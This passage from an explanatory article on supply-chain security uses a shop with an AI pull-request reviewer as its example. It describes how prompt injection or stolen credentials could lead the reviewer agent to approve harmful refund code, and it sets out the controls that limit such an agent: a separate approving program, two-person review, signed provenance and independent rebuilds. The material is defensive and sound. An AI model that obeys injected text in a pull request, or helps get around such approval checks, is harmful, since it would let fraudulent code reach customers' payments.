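GitHub's *Threat Detection* describes a further job that checks for prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code before any of these actions takes effect. This is useful for an agent that writes code, but a reviewer agent may output only a single word, which gives the job almost nothing to examine. If the job also used a language model to read the pull request, it would in effect be a second reviewer, and text written by the pull request's author could mislead it too. OWASP advises teams to treat one agent's output as untrusted input when they pass it to another.

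The shop gets more protection by giving the approving account to a small program that never interprets the author's code or prose. When the agent's verdict is "approve", this program fetches the list of changed files and the latest commit from GitHub. It submits an approval only if all of the following are true:

- Every changed file is in the help-page folder.
- The latest commit is the one the agent reviewed.
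- The required checks have passed.

A misleading description has no effect on these comparisons. An attacker who controls the agent couldn't get the refund change approved this way, and he wouldn't find the approving account's credentials on the agent's machine. He could still put a false refund phone number on a help page. Copilot's path limit provides some of the same protection for teams that don't want to maintain such a program.

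### Different people for writing, approving and releasing

Requiring two accounts to agree on a change helps only if different people control them. SLSA warns that one person may open a pull request from one account and approve it from another. Bots make this easier because an engineer who can influence a bot with approval rights can get the bot's approval as well as give her own.

Suppose one of the shop's payments engineers also administers the reviewer agent. She could write a change, adjust the agent's settings so that it approves, and satisfy a one-approval rule by herself. SLSA mentions two common remedies: barring bots from contributing or reviewing, or requiring more human reviews where bots take part. The shop could also have someone who doesn't write payment code administer the agent.

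Stolen accounts create a similar problem. An attacker who steals a payments engineer's account can open a pull request from his own account and approve it with the stolen one, which gets around GitHub's ban on approving your own pull request. SLSA's two-person rule addresses this, because the attacker's own account doesn't count as a trusted person. The shop could get the same effect by requiring a second human approval for anything from outside the company.

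A third person should control the release, and the deployment gate should block self-approval. In a team of four, finding three people for each change may be impractical. The team could instead have a program release the change after the checks described below, as long as neither the author nor the approver can edit those checks.

Workflow files need protection, just as payment code does. Testing a change means running code that its author wrote, so the test job should have no secrets and only read access. It should also follow a workflow that the pull request can't alter.

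Administrators can weaken all of these rules. An earlier edition of SLSA gives the example of a repository administrator who removes a branch rule, pushes a change and restores the rule to hide what happened. If the company sets the rule for the whole organisation, a repository administrator can't remove it. An organisation administrator still can, but fewer people hold that role.

The agent's account should have no permission to edit its instructions, its list of approved paths or the rules on the main branch. GitHub recommends sending audit logs to a separate monitoring system, with alerts for edits to workflow files and attempts to bypass rules. The logs record when an agent session took place but not each step it took. Administrators can read the full transcripts for 28 days but can't export them. If the shop became suspicious of an approval six weeks later, it could identify the session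 but might not be able to find out what the agent had done.

The shop's exemption for help pages conflicts with some of this advice. SLSA describes a company that requires two-person review of everything except documentation, defined as files ending in `.md`. An attacker submits a harmful program with a `.md` filename, and somebody later runs it. SLSA recommends abolishing such exceptions. GitHub's guidance for large companies also recommends requiring human review of all changes, even though GitHub sells an AI reviewer whose approval can count toward required approvals.

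If the shop keeps the exemption, it should at least make sure the folder contains only text and the pipeline never runs anything from it. The main remaining risk is then a misleading page, which the shop can correct once somebody notices it.

### From an approved commit to the running program

These separations prevent a compromised agent from getting the refund change into the main branch alone. The attacker could still wait for an engineer to approve a legitimate change, then try to substitute his own code before it reaches customers. To stop him, the shop has to verify that the program it runs was built from the approved code.

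The link starts with the commit's identifier. Git, the system that GitHub is built on, calculates it from the commit's contents and history, so any edit produces a different identifier. When the payments engineer approves the five-second wait, his approval should apply only to the identifier of the commit he reviewed.

Merging makes this harder because it can create a new commit that no one has approved. It can also add a branch's earlier commits to the main branch's history. If one of those commits is harmful and another undoes it, the combined diff shows neither, but a later check that accepts any commit from the main branch's history would accept the harmful one. SLSA's remedy is to merge the reviewed diff as a single new commit or to review every commit separately.

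When a team collects several approved changes before merging them, nobody has reviewed the combined version. SLSA requires the source system to issue a signed statement that the combined version contains only the approved changes, applied in order.

Most teams rely on GitHub's records to show who approved what. SLSA mentions gittuf, a tool for managing the cryptographic keys of a repository's contributors and enforcing rules for its branches and tags. An engineer signs with a private key, and the team checks the signature against the matching public key. If the engineer keeps the private key on a separate device, a thief who has only the engineer's GitHub password can't produce the signature.

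Next, the pipeline runs tests and static analysis on the exact commit that the engineer approved. It takes the existing tests and the analysis rules from the main branch or another protected place. The author's new tests also run, but they don't replace the old ones. OWASP warns that tests provide no independent assurance if the same agent wrote them and the code, since they may accept the agent's mistakes. OWASP also recommends flagging any change that deletes tests or reduces the number of conditions they check.

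The build platform then fetches the approved commit, builds the program and calculates its cryptographic fingerprint, a short code produced from the whole file by a method such as SHA-256. Changing even one character of the program changes the fingerprint. The platform signs a provenance record that contains the fingerprint, the source and the build instructions. SLSA specifies what the record must contain and recommends writing it in the format of in-toto, a framework for signed statements about each step in producing software.

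SLSA's build levels indicate how hard the record is to fake. At Level 1, a record exists but may be unsigned, so forging it is trivial. At Level 2, a hosted platform generates and signs the record, so tampering after the build can be detected. At Level 3, the platform also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key away from the steps that the project controls. Those steps run the project's own code and its dependencies, so if they could read the key, a malicious dependency could sign a false record.

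SLSA points out that provenance "doesn't do anything unless somebody inspects it". The shop therefore needs a deployment check, a program that inspects the provenance record before production accepts the package.

| What the deployment check compares | What a mismatch would reveal |
|---|---|
| The package's fingerprint with the one in the record | Somebody altered or replaced the package after the build. |
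| The signature with the keys of trusted build platforms | Somebody forged the record or used another platform. |
| The source with the shop's own repository and main branch | The code came from an outsider's copy or an unprotected branch. |
| The build instructions and options with the expected ones | Somebody added a step or changed a setting. |
| The commit with the shop's record of approvals | The code changed after approval or never had one. |

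The first four comparisons follow SLSA's guidance on verifying builds. The last also needs a trustworthy record from the source system, because a build record shows which commit the platform used but not who approved it.

An attacker who can edit the expected values can make any of these comparisons succeed. SLSA calls for some form of authorisation, such as two-party review, before anyone changes them. It also describes a method that is easier to set up, in which the check accepts the first version and raises an alert if a later one differs. However, if the first version came from the wrong place, the check would treat that place as normal.

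### A second build by another party

The deployment check depends on the build platform being secure. Attackers who control the platform, as they did at SolarWinds, can insert code and have the platform sign a record that looks correct. SLSA states that even Level 3 doesn't cover a compromised platform, and leaves verifiers to decide which platforms to trust.

Reproducible builds let a second party check the platform's work. A build is reproducible if repeating it with the same inputs gives a bit-for-bit identical file. The second party can then build the program from the approved commit on separate machines and compare fingerprints. If the shop's platform had added a backdoor, the two fingerprints would differ. The shop can hold the release until the fingerprints match. If it compares them only after release, it will learn of any tampering after customers have received the program.

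SLSA distinguishes a reproducible build from a "verified reproducible" one, which two or more independent platforms have carried out. A reproducible build doesn't protect against a compromised platform unless someone repeats it on another one.

The second builder must be independent for the same reason a second reviewer must be. If both builders run the same pipeline software, an attacker could use one flaw in it to compromise both and produce matching fingerprints. The comparison covers only the step from source to program, so both builders would faithfully build the refund change if it were in the approved source. The comparison also doesn't protect against a harmful dependency that both builders download.

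### What each control does against five threats

The table covers attempts to get harmful payment code into production. "In part" means a control works only against some versions of the threat, or only if a person or a test detects the fault.

| Control | Misled reviewer agent | Stolen agent credentials | Stolen author account | Code changed after approval | Altered build system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
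| Agent without write access or secrets, plus a separate approving program | Prevents in part | Prevents in part | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| Approval by a payments engineer | Prevents in part | Prevents in part | Prevents in part | Untouched | Untouched |
| Approval tied to an exact commit | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Prevents | Untouched |
| Tests and static analysis from trusted definitions | Prevents in part | Prevents in part | Prevents in part | Prevents in part | Untouched |
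| Signed provenance and a deployment check | Untouched | Untouched | Prevents in part | Prevents | Prevents in part |
| Independent rebuild | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Prevents if the release waits for it, otherwise detects |
| Alerts from audit logs | Untouched | Detects in part | Detects in part | Detects in part | Detects in part |

Three of the partial entries need explaining. The approving program prevents a misled agent from approving payment code, but not from approving a bad help page. If someone steals an author's account, the deployment check can block a release built from an unmerged branch, but it accepts the thief's code once an engineer has approved it. If someone alters the build system, the deployment check catches a package that was replaced after the build, but not one that the compromised platform produced and signed.

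Cryptographic controls are strongest where the attacker changes something after an honest approval. They do nothing about a misled reviewer, because the code that runs is the same code that the agent approved. The threats that SLSA lists as not currently addressed include a reviewer tricked into approving bad code, a reviewer who approves without looking, and two trusted people who conspire.

For the refund change, then, the shop depends on the payments engineer and on tests. If he reads only the compromised agent's summary, the shop has only the tests. OWASP recommends reading every file in an agent-generated pull request, because reviewers who focus on the requested change tend to miss edits elsewhere.

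### Where the controls stop working

Provenance shows where a program came from, but it doesn't show whether the program is safe. If the engineer overlooks the refund code, the build platform will sign an accurate record of a harmful program, and the deployment check will accept it. The same can happen when attackers take over a legitimate release process, as happened with the Red Hat packages.

Tests find only the faults they are designed to detect. If the harmful code affects refunds at random, a test that issues 100 refunds has about a 10% chance of including an affected one. The attacker could lower that chance further by targeting only refunds that don't resemble test data.

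A check on results would work better here. Every night, the shop could compare the card processor's list of refunds with the original payments and look for money sent to a different card. If the shop makes 200 refunds a day, the attacker would receive one about every five days, and the shop would learn of the first within a day. The comparison detects the theft without preventing it, but it doesn't depend on the author, any reviewer or the build system. Like any other rule, it works only if the shop has thought of this kind of fraud in advance.

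Insiders who work together can defeat a two-party rule. SLSA suggests adding reviewers or requiring more senior ones, but notes that this brings diminishing returns. The shop could also choose the approver at random from its payments engineers, as Clark and Wilson's paper suggested.

A dishonest engineer who can steer the AI reviewer needs no accomplice to get its approval, so the organization should leave that approval out when it counts how many people an attacker would have to corrupt.

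Administrators can also bypass the approval gate if they are allowed to merge emergency fixes without approval, and doing so can interfere with later checks. SLSA requires a source system to track whether each control has operated without interruption. If an organization switches off required reviews for an hour, that record has to restart from a new commit. A deployment check that requires reviewed code would then block the emergency fix, and the engineer would have to bypass that check too.

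The shop can avoid many of these bypasses by allowing one engineer to restore a recent release. That version already has its approvals and provenance, so the deployment check can accept it without an exception. The permission should cover only the last few releases, because an attacker might otherwise bring back an old version with a known flaw. For emergencies that need new code, the bypass could expire after an hour, alert a second engineer and require a full review the next morning. That review can expose misuse only after the code has run.

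### Delay and upkeep

GitHub and SLSA describe the drawbacks of these controls but don't measure them. GitHub acknowledges that waiting for a person to approve Copilot's workflows slows feedback on whether its code passes the tests. SLSA says that Build Level 3 usually requires significant changes to existing build platforms. It also says that several independent in-house rebuilds of closed-source software are likely to be prohibitively expensive, and many companies won't give an outsider their source code. SLSA therefore makes verified reproducible builds optional.

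Much of the work doesn't grow with the number of changes. Assessing a build platform is slow and needs specialists, but checking a signature and a fingerprint is automatic, so SLSA recommends that teams share a few well-protected platforms. A team that uses a hosted platform can leave most of the hardening to the provider, though it must then trust the provider's administrators.

A second build adds mostly machine time. If a build takes ten minutes and the shop makes 20 releases a day, rebuilding them all uses another 200 minutes of computing. The two builds can run at the same time, so customers would rarely wait longer. Mismatched fingerprints are a larger burden, because an engineer has to find out whether someone has attacked the platform or the build merely included the current time.

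The deployment check also needs upkeep. Whenever the team changes its build instructions, two people have to update the expected values, or the check will block the next legitimate release. If this happens often, engineers will be tempted to switch the check off or make it accept any value, and it will then stop very little.

A small shop should start with the protections that take the least work, which are mostly settings. It can take secrets and write access away from the agent, dismiss approvals after new commits, and require a person to approve changes to workflows and instruction files. These measures directly limit what a compromised reviewer can do. Signed provenance and a deployment check are worth adding once the shop has a stable build process. An independent rebuild makes sense mainly for software that many other organisations install, because a single altered build could reach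 thousands of them.
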